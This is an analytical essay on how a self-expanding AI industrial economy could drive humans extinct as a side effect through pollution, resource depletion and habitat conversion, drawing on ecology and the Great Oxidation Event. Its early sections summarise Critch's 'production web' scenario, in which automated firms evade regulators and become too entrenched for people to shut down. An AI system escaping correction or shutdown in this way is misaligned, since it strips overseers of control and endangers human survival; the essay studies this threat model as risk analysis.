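# Waste, depletion and loss of habitat: three ways a growing AI economy could cause human extinction without intending it

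## Extinction as a side effect, and what an AI industrial economy is

A species suffers non-hostile extinction when a system kills all of its members without targeting them and without gaining from their deaths as such. For example, farmers who clear a small island's forest for crops can wipe out a bird that lives only there, perhaps without ever noticing it. The damage usually comes from an expanding system, meaning anything that grows by making more of itself, such as a microbe, a group of plants or an economy. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think humans could die out this way, as a by-product of an economy that machines run and enlarge.

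Other ways of wiping out a species are more direct. Ranchers shoot wolves because the wolves compete with them for sheep. In many AI-risk scenarios, a system kills people because they might switch it off. Eighteenth-century hunters killed off Steller's sea cow, a large marine mammal, for its meat within about thirty years of its discovery. If the victims in these cases were impossible to kill, the ranchers would go on losing sheep, the AI system would still face people able to switch it off, and the hunters would go without meat. In the case of the island bird, the farmers would bring in the same crop even if the birds survived.

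A process that begins as a side effect of economic growth may end in deliberate killing. People will object when an AI economy takes over their fields, and if they fight back, they become an obstacle to its growth.

### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, told the AI version as a story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In the story, competing technology firms sell software that recommends business decisions, and managers discover that it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that decline to use it fall behind. Automated firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can operate without input from other companies, and the human staff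 leave with generous retirement packages.

People benefit from this for some time. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers are harmed, and regulators can no longer track the firms' dealings once the firms stop using ordinary banks. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives leave out human survival, the facilities are too well defended and too closely tied to basic needs for anyone to shut them down. Critch devotes one sentence to the deaths. People die out because the economy slowly uses up or ruins things that they need and machines do not, and his examples are farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

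No company in the story intends to kill anyone. Critch gives two other versions, one in which engineers lose their jobs before managers do and one in which banks and governments adapt and demand better reporting, and both end the same way. He calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, where the rest carry on if one walker is distracted, no matter who is in front. In the production web, competitive pressure to produce keeps the process going, so correcting or closing one firm would not stop it. He credits earlier versions of the idea to the blogger Scott Alexander, who coined the term "ascended economy" for a self-contained network of companies without humans, and to Turchin and Denkenberger, who described such an economy as a creation of market forces.

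Three years later, he named causes of death more directly. Critch (2024), *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, describes a scenario in which humanity gradually cedes control of the Earth to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans can do, and dies out through "pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict, or all three". He considers this more likely than extinction through a sudden loss of control over one of the first AGI systems. He expects it would most likely happen through the automation of industries that can together "fully sustain a non-human economy".

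Both lists mix different mechanisms. Pollution does harm through what an economy emits, and resource depletion through what it uses up. Armed conflict is not a side effect, because the harm is deliberate. The 2021 list names the things lost but not how people lose them. Farmland can be covered by factories and solar panels, or become too contaminated to farm. Drinking water can run short because industry evaporates it, or it can turn toxic. Critch does not rank or quantify these losses, so a reader cannot tell how large the economy would have to be before any of them killed people. He aimed to describe a problem before anyone had a solution, and a list of examples was enough for that. Preventing these losses also requires knowing how each would happen, because a cap on emissions would not help a town whose water an industrial plant has bought.

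### What such an economy would need

An AI industrial economy is a network of AI-run mines, factories, power plants and computing centres that can maintain and expand itself without human labour. Doing without human labour is the hardest condition to meet, because the network has to make every part that wears out, the machines that make those parts, and so on back to mining the ore.

In *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, works out what an AI industrial economy would involve. Binder uses US government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Steel requires ore, coal and electricity; machinery requires steel, electronics and plastics; and a factory requires concrete, steel and machinery. Binder then replaces the workforce with robots and computers, assuming a humanoid robot that costs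 $30,000 to build and draws about 1 kilowatt. A server drawing about 12 kilowatts would do the thinking of more than a hundred workers, but that figure rests on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more in either direction.

Robots and chips make up only a small share of an AI industrial economy's output. In the fastest-growing version of this economy, machinery, metals, construction and energy account for a far larger share of production than they do now. It would therefore resemble heavy industry without a workforce more than a very large data centre. Most of its waste, and most of its demand for land and water, would come from smelters, cement works and power stations.

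An AI industrial economy would not need food, drinking water or breathable air. An economy that depends on human workers must keep all three available or lose its labour. The AI economy would still need land for its power supply, and probably water for cooling, but it could keep growing after conditions had become lethal for people.

No such economy exists today. Binder (2026), in the August 2026 magazine article *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, wrote that the factories and machines it would take "do not yet exist" and that current AI systems were not close to AGI. Today's data centres depend on long supply chains staffed by many people. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, describes a shortage of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use and expects it to last at least through the end of 2027. It also reports a shortage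 of gas turbines, slow grid connections and local opposition to new sites.

### The industrial explosion argument

Whether an AI industrial economy could become large enough to matter depends on how fast it could copy itself. In the present economy, extra factories are of little use without extra workers, so people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment goes to replacing worn-out equipment. Advocates of the case for fast growth argue that if machines could do all the work, including building more machines, owners could put most output back into new capacity and growth would compound. They call the result an industrial explosion. Binder estimates that each doubling would take about one year, which he notes is in line with several earlier estimates, including that of Davidson and Hadshar (2025).

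In 2022, the physical capital of American manufacturing was worth about twice the value that manufacturing added in a year, according to US government data. If all of that added value went into new factories and equipment, the capital stock would double in about two years. This rough calculation overstates the speed of growth in some respects, but skilled AI management might get two to four times as much out of the same equipment, which would bring the estimated doubling time back to around a year.

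Binder's own method tracks each good separately. In a steadily growing economy, every industry has to produce enough to supply the materials other industries use up, replace worn-out equipment, and add to the stock of equipment. The largest growth rate *g* at which every industry can do this is called the von Neumann growth rate. Capital then grows as e^(*gt*) and doubles every (ln 2)/*g* years. For factories running at wartime intensity, Binder calculates *g* = 0.788 a year, which gives a doubling time of 0.693/0.788 years, or a little under eleven months.

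Different assumptions move the figure less than one might expect. The table collects results from both of Binder's pieces.

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories at wartime intensity, all output reinvested | just under 11 months |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels | closer to two years than one |
| Robots and computing ten times dearer, factories at today's running hours | just over two years |
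| First doubling of electricity output, starting from today's economy | about four years |
| Second doubling of electricity output | about two more years |

Growth would start slowly because the present economy produces plenty of consumer goods but few of the machine tools that an automated economy would need first. A robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would earn back its $30,000 cost in six weeks, but the economy could not grow that fast, because mines, power stations and factory buildings take much longer to build than robots.

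Some advocates expect growth to accelerate from there. Based on other industries, they estimate that the number of robots might have to double between one and five times before robots became cheap enough to double the growth rate. To suggest how fast growth could eventually become, they point to animals, which they treat as self-copying machines with brains. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. These figures are guesses, as the advocates more or less admit. They leave resource limits out of the growth calculation for simplicity, and put the initial doubling time at about a year in one place and a few years in another. They also acknowledge that humans may choose to stop the process.

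Economists disagree about the argument. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would by itself "dramatically raise the growth rate", even if machines did no research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in a preliminary paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.: How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, argue that growth would be held back by weak links, which are tasks that machines do badly or slowly and that the rest of production depends on. Binder replies that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This reply is strongest when most people can learn the remaining task. Advanced chips might be another kind of weak link. When commenters on Binder's technical post asked how fast chipmakers could expand, he doubted that chips would hold growth back but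 conceded that he had not looked into it in detail.

Another difficulty is demand. One commenter on the same post, referring to predictions that the economy will double every month, asked "who is buying a car every other day?" Another replied by imagining automated factories spreading over an alien planet whose native creatures don't matter to the builder. The factories can double whether or not the creatures want the product. The first commenter objected that this assumes humans have already lost control, and was told that people who kept control might still put the output into an arms race. So the argument requires either an economy that has stopped serving consumers, as in Critch's story, or rulers with unlimited uses for hardware.

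A forum user who shared Moorhouse's (2026) podcast interview with Binder thought the analyses showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables assume full automation when they estimate the economy's speed, and it is uncertain whether full automation will happen.

### Present energy use and the arithmetic of doublings

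Energy use is a convenient measure of an economy's physical size, because digging up, melting or moving anything takes energy. A watt is a rate of energy use, one joule per second, and a resting human body uses roughly 100 watts. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a terawatt (TW) is a thousand gigawatts. World energy statistics are usually yearly totals in exajoules (EJ), each a billion billion joules. Dividing a total by the 31.5 million seconds in a year gives the average rate.

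The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 EJ, or about 19 TW. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) gives the IEA's figure as 655 EJ, or nearly 21 TW. Roughly 20 TW is a fair baseline, equal to about 2,400 watts per person.

Data centres account for very little of it. According to the IEA, they used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 GW, which is under 0.3% of 20 TW. A power station that burns fuel may use three units of energy for each unit of electricity it delivers, but even tripling the figure leaves it below 1%, and much of that electricity serves ordinary computing. The IEA expects data centres to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about double the 2025 figure.

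A doubling here means a twofold increase in the economy's energy use. After *n* doublings from the present, energy use is 20 × 2ⁿ terawatts, so ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. The last column below assumes growth of 1.3% a year, the rate at which world energy demand grew in 2025 according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). At that rate, one doubling takes about 54 years.

| Doublings | Multiple of today | Energy use (TW) | Years at one doubling a year | Years at 1.3% growth |
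|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 40 | 1 | 54 |
| 3 | 8 | 160 | 3 | 161 |
| 5 | 32 | 640 | 5 | 268 |
| 7 | 128 | 2,560 | 7 | 376 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20,480 | 10 | 537 |

About thirteen doublings would bring energy use up to the whole of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Counting in doublings makes errors in the estimates matter less. The two estimates of present energy use differ by about an eighth of a doubling, and being wrong about a limit by a factor of ten moves it by only 3.3 doublings. Growth by doubling also means that an economy can reach a limit abruptly. An economy using one hundredth of the energy at which some harm turned lethal would be fewer than seven doublings away from that level, and it would still be at half that level one doubling before reaching it. A lower starting point adds doublings, so an AI industrial economy that grew out of today's data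 centres alone, at 55 GW, would need about eight and a half just to match the world's current energy use.

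## Waste, depletion and conversion defined, with tests for telling them apart

An expanding system can kill off a species as a side effect in three ways, which Critch's lists do not distinguish. It can poison the species with what it gives off (waste), use up something the species also needs (depletion), or occupy or remake the area where the species lives (conversion).

A simple model describes each route in one line. *X* is the size of the system, such as the number of bacteria, the area of forest or the amount of energy used.

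| Route | Model | The victims die out when |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by waste | Each year the waste *W* rises by *eX* and falls by what sinks remove | *W* rises above a lethal threshold |
| Depletion of a shared input | Each year the input *R* rises by the supply *S* and falls by *uX* + *vN* | *R* falls below the minimum they need |
| Conversion of space | The remaining area is *A* − *aX* | The remaining area falls below the minimum they need |

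The letters *e*, *u* and *a* stand for the waste, consumption and land per unit of the system. *N* is the number of victims and *v* is the amount each of them uses. A sink is a process or store that removes a waste and so delays its build-up, as rain does when it washes soot out of the air. The victims' own use matters because it can use up what remains of an input that the system has already depleted. For example, a town that draws the same amount from a river every year may empty it once a factory upstream takes most of the flow.

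The amount of waste and the input left depend on all that a system has emitted and consumed so far, while the area left depends only on its current size. A system that stops growing takes no more land, but it still emits and consumes at the same rate, so waste can keep rising, or the input keep falling, until the victims die.

Real organisms do not all die at one exact level. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* (Ratzke and Gore, 2018) models bacteria that make their surroundings more acidic or more alkaline. Each species' growth rate follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at its preferred acidity. The lethal threshold is the point at which growth no longer makes up for deaths. The outcomes did not depend on the exact shape of the curve, which gives some support to using a single number as a shortcut.

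### The intervention test

We can tell which route is killing a species by asking which single change would save it. If filtering the system's exhaust would save the species, the route is poisoning by waste. If replenishing what the system consumes would save it, the route is depletion. If moving the installations elsewhere would save it, the route is conversion of space.

Moving the installations singles out conversion only if their waste and their use of resources still affect people as before. If a smelter simply left town, its smoke and its demand for water would go with it, so the move would help the town whether the harm came from waste, depletion or conversion. We therefore have to imagine that the smelter still sends the same smoke to the town and draws on the same reservoir from its new site, though nobody could arrange this in practice.

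Ecologists run real versions of the test on plants, because some plants both suppress their neighbours with chemicals (allelopathy) and compete with them for water and nutrients. *Separation of Allelopathy from Resource Competition Using Rice/Barnyardgrass Mixed-Cultures* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2012) describes how Nilsson used both kinds of intervention in an experiment on a dwarf shrub. Activated carbon in the soil soaked up the shrub's toxins, and plastic pipes kept its roots away from its neighbours' roots.

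A study by He and colleagues took another approach. They grew barnyardgrass, a common weed of rice fields, in tanks of nutrient solution alongside two varieties of rice. They then grew the weed without rice in the solution left over from the mixed tanks, so that any remaining harm would come from chemicals in the water. Next to a variety that releases toxins, the weed's roots were 58% shorter than normal, and the leftover solution alone shortened them by 41%. Chemicals therefore accounted for about 71% of the harm to the roots. For an ordinary variety, the share was 28%. This calculation assumes that the two kinds of harm add up and that the leftover solution still contained enough nutrients, since a shortage would look like poisoning.

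Interventions can also have effects of their own. In *The Specific Impacts of Allelopathy and Resource Competition from Artemisia frigida* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2024), activated carbon stunted two of the three grassland species in the experiment and boosted the roots of the third, even in pots without the toxic plant. To measure competition for resources, the researchers had to compare pots that all contained carbon. A filter on a power station would raise a similar problem, because supplying its energy and materials causes some further depletion and conversion.

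A fall in an input does not prove depletion either. Maurer (1984), in *Interference and Exploitation in Bird Communities*, found good evidence that birds reduce the number of insects around them but little evidence that this slows the growth of other bird populations. In one of the better tests, Minot removed broods of blue tits from an English oak wood. Great tit nestlings there then weighed more than those in a comparison area, and heavier nestlings are more likely to survive.

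### How the routes relate to ecologists' terms

Ecologists study all three routes but divide them differently. They mainly distinguish exploitation competition, in which one species removes a resource and leaves less for another, from interference competition, in which one species' activities prevent another from using a resource. *An Experimental Study of Diffuse Competition in Harvester Ants* (Davidson, 1985) reports that a review by Thomas Schoener found one or both in 90% of more than 150 field studies, and that the two were about equally common.

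Exploitation corresponds closely to depletion, but interference covers several different things. Following Schoener, Maurer counts as interference animals defending territories, animals injuring one another when they meet, and organisms keeping others out just by occupying a spot. This last kind, space pre-emption, is the nearest equivalent to conversion. Territorial fighting is deliberate exclusion, so it falls outside non-hostile extinction. Ecologists disagree about where pre-emption belongs, and University of Texas' *Interspecific Competition* gives it a separate name alongside exploitation and interference.

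Maurer also describes "passive interference", which does harm without aggression. A bird hunting insects may scare them into hiding places where a second species cannot reach them. The second species goes hungry even though the first has not used up the insects. More catchable insects would save it, so the intervention test counts this as depletion. *R* must therefore mean the amount of an input that the victims can get, which may be less than the amount that exists.

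The word "competition" is also misleading. NC State's *Chapter 6*, a textbook chapter on the subject, defines it as an interaction in which both sides need a resource in limited supply. An AI industrial economy would not need breathable air, but it could make the air unbreathable. A better word is amensalism, which ecologists use for an interaction that harms one species and leaves the other unaffected. *Organisms as Ecosystem Engineers* (Jones, Lawton and Shachak, 1994) describes an example in which large burrowing animals churn up the seabed until species that need firm ground can no longer live there.

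Allelopathy is only loosely a form of poisoning by waste. It can help neighbours as well as harm them. The International Allelopathy Society also limits the term to secondary metabolites, which are chemicals that an organism makes but does not directly need for growth. That would exclude the oxygen that microbes gave off on the early Earth, since it came from photosynthesis itself. He and colleagues also cite evidence that some rice plants release more toxin when barnyardgrass grows beside them. This looks more like an attack on a competitor than a release of waste, so some allelopathy may not count as a side effect.

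Jones and colleagues introduced a broader term, ecosystem engineering, for organisms that change the supply of resources to other species by physically altering their surroundings. A woodpecker's hole gives bats a roost, and a coral reef changes the currents around it. Food that an organism provides with its own body does not count. The term suits conversion best, because ecosystem engineers remake places, but a dam can also deplete a river. The term fits a dissolved toxin poorly. Jones and colleagues consider humans the foremost ecosystem engineers, and think people damage the environment mainly through the unintended consequences of their engineering.

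### Hard cases

Solar panels over a field appear to take both light and space. NC State describes the same ambiguity in kudzu, a vine that covers trees and the ground they stand on, and kills the trees by blocking their sunlight. The intervention test gives two answers for the panels, because either putting lamps underneath them or moving them to a desert would save the crop. The loss is depletion if it extends beyond the ground the system covers, and conversion if it does not. Panels on one farm are conversion because they do not dim the light on the next, whereas a giant sunshade in orbit would be depletion because it would dim every farm at once.

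An algal bloom can kill fish after the algae have died. Bacteria feeding on the dead algae use up the oxygen in the water, and the fish suffocate. This is depletion, because the fish die from lack of something they need, and pumping air into the lake would save them even with the dead algae still there. Removing the dead algae in time would also save them, though that result alone would suggest poisoning. So *u* has to include the oxygen that the system's remains consume as they rot. Sewage engineers already measure waste by how much oxygen it will use up in a river.

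Carbon dioxide is harder to classify because plants live on it and it also keeps the planet warm. If an expanding group of plants removed enough of it, other plants could starve, and animals that never use the gas could freeze. Both harms count as depletion because putting the carbon dioxide back would prevent them and filtering would not, although they have different victims and different minimum levels. A species can depend on an input without consuming any of it, in which case *v* is zero. Adding too much carbon dioxide would be poisoning by waste, so the same substance can cause harm by more than one route.

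A beaver dam floods the ground upstream, destroying habitat for the land animals and plants there and creating it for fish and other aquatic life. The beavers emit nothing that a filter could catch, but moving the dam would save the flooded species, so this is conversion. The area lost is the whole pond, which can be far larger than the dam, so *a* has to count all the land a system remakes. If a stream below the dam runs dry, the species there suffer depletion instead.

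### Whether the routes can act together

The three routes are ways of dying, and one expanding system can cause all of them at once. A factory can poison a river, drain it and cover its banks. The routes can also make one another worse. A toxin becomes more concentrated as a lake shrinks, so an amount that was harmless in a full lake may kill the fish in a half-empty one.

The intervention test is harder to apply when two routes operate at once. Suppose toxic runoff and falling water levels both threaten the fish. If each would be fatal alone, the fish survive only if someone both filters the runoff and refills the lake. If the two are fatal only in combination, either remedy is enough. Anyone who tried a single remedy and saw it fail might wrongly conclude that the route it addressed was harmless.

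Ratzke and Gore found a case like this in the laboratory. The bacterium *Pseudomonas veronii* makes its surroundings more alkaline, although it prefers acidic conditions. When they grew it with *Lactobacillus plantarum*, which cannot tolerate alkaline conditions, both populations died. They then added a buffer, a chemical that resists changes in acidity and so acts as a sink. The buffer saved *P. veronii* from its own waste, but *L. plantarum* still lost the competition between them. Similarly, filters could allow any system held back by its own pollution to grow larger and take more inputs and space.

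### Five properties compared

The routes differ in how much warning they give and how far they reach.

| Property | Poisoning by waste | Depletion of a shared input | Conversion of space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before harm shows | Until waste outruns the sinks and builds up | Until use exceeds supply and reserves run down | None for anyone living on the site |
| Sharpness of threshold | Can be very sharp | Sharp if victims share the shortage equally | Gradual until the remaining area is too small |
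| Reach into refuges | As far as the waste spreads | Anywhere that relies on the same supply | Only where the system builds or remakes land |
| Recovery if the system shuts down | As fast as sinks work | As fast as the supply refills | When structures decay or someone removes them |
| Harm to the producer | Only if it cannot tolerate the waste | Yes, if the input runs out completely | None, although it runs out of room |

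The delay depends heavily on how fast the system grows. If the system grows at a rate *g* and a sink removes a fraction *k* of the waste each year, after a while the waste is about *eX*/(*g* + *k*), compared with *eX*/*g* without a sink. The system can therefore become (*g* + *k*)/*g* times as large before the waste turns lethal. For a sink that removes 10% a year, this factor is nearly nine at the present 1.3% growth in energy demand, a delay of about 170 years. If the system doubles every year, *g* is 0.693 and the factor is only 1.14, a delay of about ten weeks.

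Reserves shrink in the same way. A reservoir might hold a hundred years' worth of its own inflow. Once the system's use passes the inflow, the reservoir lasts about 98 years if use grows by 1.3% a year, and just over six years if use doubles annually.

*Ecological suicide in microbes* (Ratzke, Denk and Gore, 2018) gives the clearest evidence for a sharp threshold. A soil bacterium of the genus *Paenibacillus*, grown on sugar, released acids until the liquid was far too acidic for it. The population went straight from growing to dying, and after 24 hours the researchers found no living cells. Adding a little buffer slowed the deaths, and adding a lot prevented them. With a moderate amount, dense populations died while sparse ones survived. Moderate doses of antibiotic, alcohol or salt saved the bacteria by slowing their growth, although high doses killed them. Measuring the acidity would have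 given warning of the collapse while the cell count was still rising.

Of 119 strains of soil bacteria, the team tested about twenty that changed acidity the most, and roughly a quarter of those killed themselves in the same way. The team contrasts this with overshoot, in which a population outgrows its resources, shrinks and usually recovers at a lower level. Depletion leaves survivors more often than poisoning does because a smaller population needs less, whereas a toxin stays just as strong after some of the population dies.

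The way victims divide what is left also affects how suddenly depletion kills them. NC State distinguishes scramble competition, in which everyone's share shrinks together, from contest competition, in which some individuals secure enough at others' expense. If everyone shares a shortage equally, the whole population can fall below the minimum needed to survive at about the same time. If some keep a full share, the deaths are spread over time and a remnant may survive. Extinction then occurs only if the input falls below what even the best-placed survivors need.

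A refuge is a place where the threatened species can still live after conditions elsewhere have become lethal. The bacterial experiments had none, because the researchers kept the liquid well mixed and the acid reached every cell. The experiments show how a uniform poison works, so they are weak evidence about poisons on a planet with mountains, sealed buildings and separate oceans. A gas that mixes through the whole atmosphere comes closest to the laboratory case. Depletion spares anyone with a separate supply, such as a village with its own spring. Conversion has the shortest reach of the three, because it removes a refuge only if the system builds on it or remakes it. Ecologists' species-area relation, which links the amount of habitat to the number of species, helps estimate how much habitat a system must take to cause extinction.

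Jones and colleagues suggest judging how reversible a change is by imagining the engineers gone and asking what remains. Small birds' nests soon fall apart, but wetlands behind beaver dams can last for centuries, and peat from bog moss for hundreds or thousands of years. The same test works for all three routes if we imagine *X* dropping to zero. A waste then declines only as fast as sinks remove it, and an input with no fresh supply never comes back. Recovery can't bring back an extinct species, but slow recovery matters because it leaves survivors in danger for longer.

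Waste or depletion can slow down when it also harms the producer. In an extreme case, *Paenibacillus* permanently stopped its own growth with its waste. Ratzke and Gore also studied two species that each change the acidity in a direction that suits them and harms the other. Whichever was more common at the start drove the other extinct, and its waste never slowed it down. Similarly, some waste from an AI industrial economy could kill people long before it damaged the machines. In depletion, the producer needs the input too, but it may be able to manage on less than its victims can. Tilman's rule about which competitor wins is based on this difference.

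### An invented example with yearly doubling

A hypothetical island of 1,024 square kilometres has people and one automated factory on it. The number of factories doubles at the start of every year. Each factory covers one square kilometre, releases one tonne of toxin a year and uses one million cubic metres of water a year, so *a*, *e* and *u* all equal 1 in these units.

The soil can break down ten tonnes of toxin a year, and people die once 400 tonnes have built up. The island's only lake holds 1,000 million cubic metres when full. Rivers add 40 million a year, people use 10 million, and any surplus runs into the sea. To survive, people need at least 200 million cubic metres of water in the lake and at least 100 square kilometres of free land. The table continues past the first lethal limit as if people had survived it.

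| Year | Factories | Toxin at end of year (tonnes) | Water at end of year (million m³) | Free land (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 6 | 1,000 | 1,008 |
| 6 | 32 | 28 | 998 | 992 |
| 7 | 64 | 82 | 964 | 960 |
| 8 | 128 | 200 | 866 | 896 |
| 9 | 256 | **446** | 640 | 768 |
| 10 | 512 | 948 | **158** | 512 |
| 11 | 1,024 | 1,962 | 0 | **0** |

The toxin kills everyone in year 9, when the lake is still more than half full and three-quarters of the land is free. Different factories would reach the three limits in a different order. Cutting any one of the three values to an eighth delays its limit by exactly three years, because an eighth is three halvings.

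| Toxin per factory (*e*) | Water per factory (*u*) | Land per factory (*a*) | What kills people first | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Toxin | During year 9 |
| 1/8 | 1 | 1 | Lack of water | During year 10 |
| 1/8 | 1/8 | 1 | Lack of land | Start of year 11 |
| 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | Toxin | During year 12 |

Cleaner factories alone give the islanders one more year, because the water then runs out first. Making the factories eight times better in all three respects gives the islanders three more years.

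If land is the only limit, the danger is easy to miss. In year 7 the factories cover about 6% of the island. At the start of year 10 half of it is still free, and the next doubling covers the rest.

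## Poisoning by waste: oxygen on the early Earth

The usual natural example of poisoning by waste is the Great Oxidation Event, which began about 2.4 billion years ago, when oxygen first built up in the Earth's air. The expanding system was cyanobacteria, microbes that live on sunlight and give off oxygen. Most other microbes at the time were anaerobes, which live without oxygen. There is a sound chemical explanation for how oxygen could have poisoned them, but much weaker evidence that it killed most of them, as popular accounts often say.

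### From water to air

Photosynthesis uses light to build sugars from carbon dioxide, and it needs a supply of electrons. Older forms took electrons from hydrogen, hydrogen sulphide or dissolved iron, which were scarce in most places. Cyanobacteria took them from water:

2H₂O → O₂ + 4H⁺ + 4e⁻

The cell uses the electrons and hydrogen ions, and most of the oxygen leaks out. Water was almost unlimited, so cyanobacteria could grow wherever they had light and nutrients. *A productivity collapse to end Earth's Great Oxidation* (Hodgskiss, Crockford and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that the new process made life on Earth about a thousand times more productive.

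Most of the oxygen soon disappeared. When a cyanobacterium dies, other microbes can use oxygen to break down its remains, and this uses about as much oxygen as the cell released when it made them. Oxygen is left over only if mud buries the remains first.

Two large sinks then absorbed the surplus. One was dissolved iron in the oceans, which hot springs on the sea floor kept topping up. Oxygen turned the iron into rust, which sank. The other was a mixture of gases, mainly hydrogen from volcanoes and methane from microbes. Methane, for example, reacts with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water:

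CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

Oxygen began to build up in the air once the surplus exceeded what the sinks could remove. This may have happened without any increase in cyanobacteria. Suppose the cyanobacteria left a surplus of 100 units of oxygen a year and the sinks could absorb 105, so that none built up. If volcanoes then became less active and the sinks could absorb only 99, one unit would stay in the air every year.

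Nobody knows how long the sinks absorbed oxygen as fast as cyanobacteria produced it. According to *Vacuum ultraviolet photodissociation of sulfur dioxide* (2023), cyanobacteria may have evolved their form of photosynthesis shortly before the Great Oxidation Event, or as early as 3.8 billion years ago. Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues (2023), in *An evolutionary timescale for Bacteria calibrated using the Great Oxidation Event*, accept chemical evidence that this form of photosynthesis existed by 3.2 billion years ago. If that date is right, cyanobacteria released oxygen for almost 800 million years before it built up in the air.

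### What sulphur isotopes show

The best evidence for the date comes from sulphur in old sediments. Sulphur has four stable isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. Nearly all chemical and biological processes sort them by mass, so a process that changes the share of sulphur-34 by 10 parts per thousand changes the share of sulphur-33 by about 5.15. Geochemists measure departures from this rule as

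Δ³³S ≈ δ³³S − 0.515 × δ³⁴S

where each δ is the difference from a standard sample in parts per thousand. Ultraviolet light breaks the rule when it splits sulphur dioxide in the air, and gives some sulphur compounds a positive Δ³³S and others a negative one.

These compounds reach the ground separately only if the air contains almost no oxygen. Otherwise oxygen converts them all to the same compound, and the differences average out. At higher levels, oxygen forms an ozone layer that blocks the ultraviolet light. The signal disappears from sediments once oxygen rises above about a millionth of its present level, or roughly 0.2 parts per million of air. Geologists commonly date that change to between about 2.46 and 2.43 billion years ago.

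Such a low level of oxygen would probably have harmed few anaerobes. The sulphur therefore dates when oxygen began to be produced faster than the sinks could remove it, and oxygen may have become dangerous much later. *Marine phosphorus and atmospheric oxygen were coupled during the Great Oxidation Event* (2025) gives a later peak of between 1% and 40% of the present level, followed by a collapse before 2.06 billion years ago.

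The date is also in dispute. Philippot and colleagues (2018), in *Globally asynchronous sulphur isotope signals require re-definition of the Great Oxidation Event*, argue that the signal ends at different times in different regions. Rivers can wear down old rock and wash its sulphur into new sediment, which might preserve the signal for a hundred million years or more after the air changed.

In *The Great Oxidation Event preceded a Paleoproterozoic “snowball Earth”*, Warke, Di Rocco and colleagues (2020) tested this on drill cores from north-west Russia. An older formation has the signal of oxygen-free air, but limestone in a younger one lacks it. The ages of nearby igneous rocks put the change between 2,501 and 2,434 million years ago. The signal returns higher up, but only in layers where glaciers or strong currents had dumped debris from older rocks. Old rocks therefore did pass their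 signal to younger ones, but in these cores this did not hide the change for long. Warke and colleagues conclude that the change came at roughly the same time in Russia, North America and South Africa, but leave open whether this was also true in western Australia.

### Why oxygen is poisonous

Oxygen does most of its damage after picking up stray electrons inside a cell. One extra electron turns an oxygen molecule into superoxide, and two turn it into hydrogen peroxide. Both attack the clusters of iron and sulphur atoms that many enzymes need. Iron that comes loose from these clusters then reacts with the peroxide:

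Fe²⁺ + H₂O₂ → Fe³⁺ + OH⁻ + OH•

The last product, the hydroxyl radical, damages almost any molecule it contacts, including DNA. Organisms that live in air have enzymes that remove superoxide and peroxide before they build up. A microbe without enough of these enzymes stops growing or dies when exposed to oxygen. Early microbes probably depended heavily on iron-sulphur clusters, which form easily in iron-rich, oxygen-free water.

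Cyanobacteria had to cope with oxygen first, because they produced it inside their own cells. Davín, Woodcroft and colleagues (2025) infer in *A geological timescale for bacterial evolution and oxygen adaptation* that the ancestor of cyanobacteria could probably use oxygen before the Great Oxidation Event. Astrobiology's *Machine learning helps construct an evolutionary timeline of bacteria* (2025) dates this ability to around 3.2 billion years ago, possibly before cyanobacteria could produce oxygen.

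Cyanobacteria are still not fully protected from the oxygen they produce. Many of them turn nitrogen gas into a nutrient with an enzyme that oxygen destroys. Some use the enzyme only at night, when photosynthesis stops, and others keep it in thick-walled cells that produce no oxygen.

### Lost methane and the Huronian glaciations

Oxygen may also have killed organisms that were never exposed to it, by cooling the planet. The Sun was about a sixth dimmer than now, and methane may have helped keep the oceans from freezing. Oxygen reacts with methane to form carbon dioxide, which traps less heat per molecule. In a colder climate, rocks remove carbon dioxide from the air more slowly, so volcanic carbon dioxide builds up and eventually warms the planet again. That takes around a million years, and in the meantime ice can spread and reflect more sunlight.

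This could help explain the Huronian glaciations, a series of ice ages between about 2.4 and 2.1 billion years ago that left three layers of glacial debris near Lake Huron in Canada. Some geologists think that ice covered nearly the whole planet at least once, a state called snowball Earth. Others doubt it, partly because the glacial layers alternate with rocks that formed in milder conditions.

The methane explanation works only if oxygen rose before the ice spread. In the Russian cores, glacial deposits lie about 60 metres above layers that formed after the change in sulphur. Warke and colleagues match these deposits to a glaciation in South Africa that ended by about 2,423 million years ago. Oxygen therefore came first, so a global glaciation cannot have led to oxygen-producing photosynthesis.

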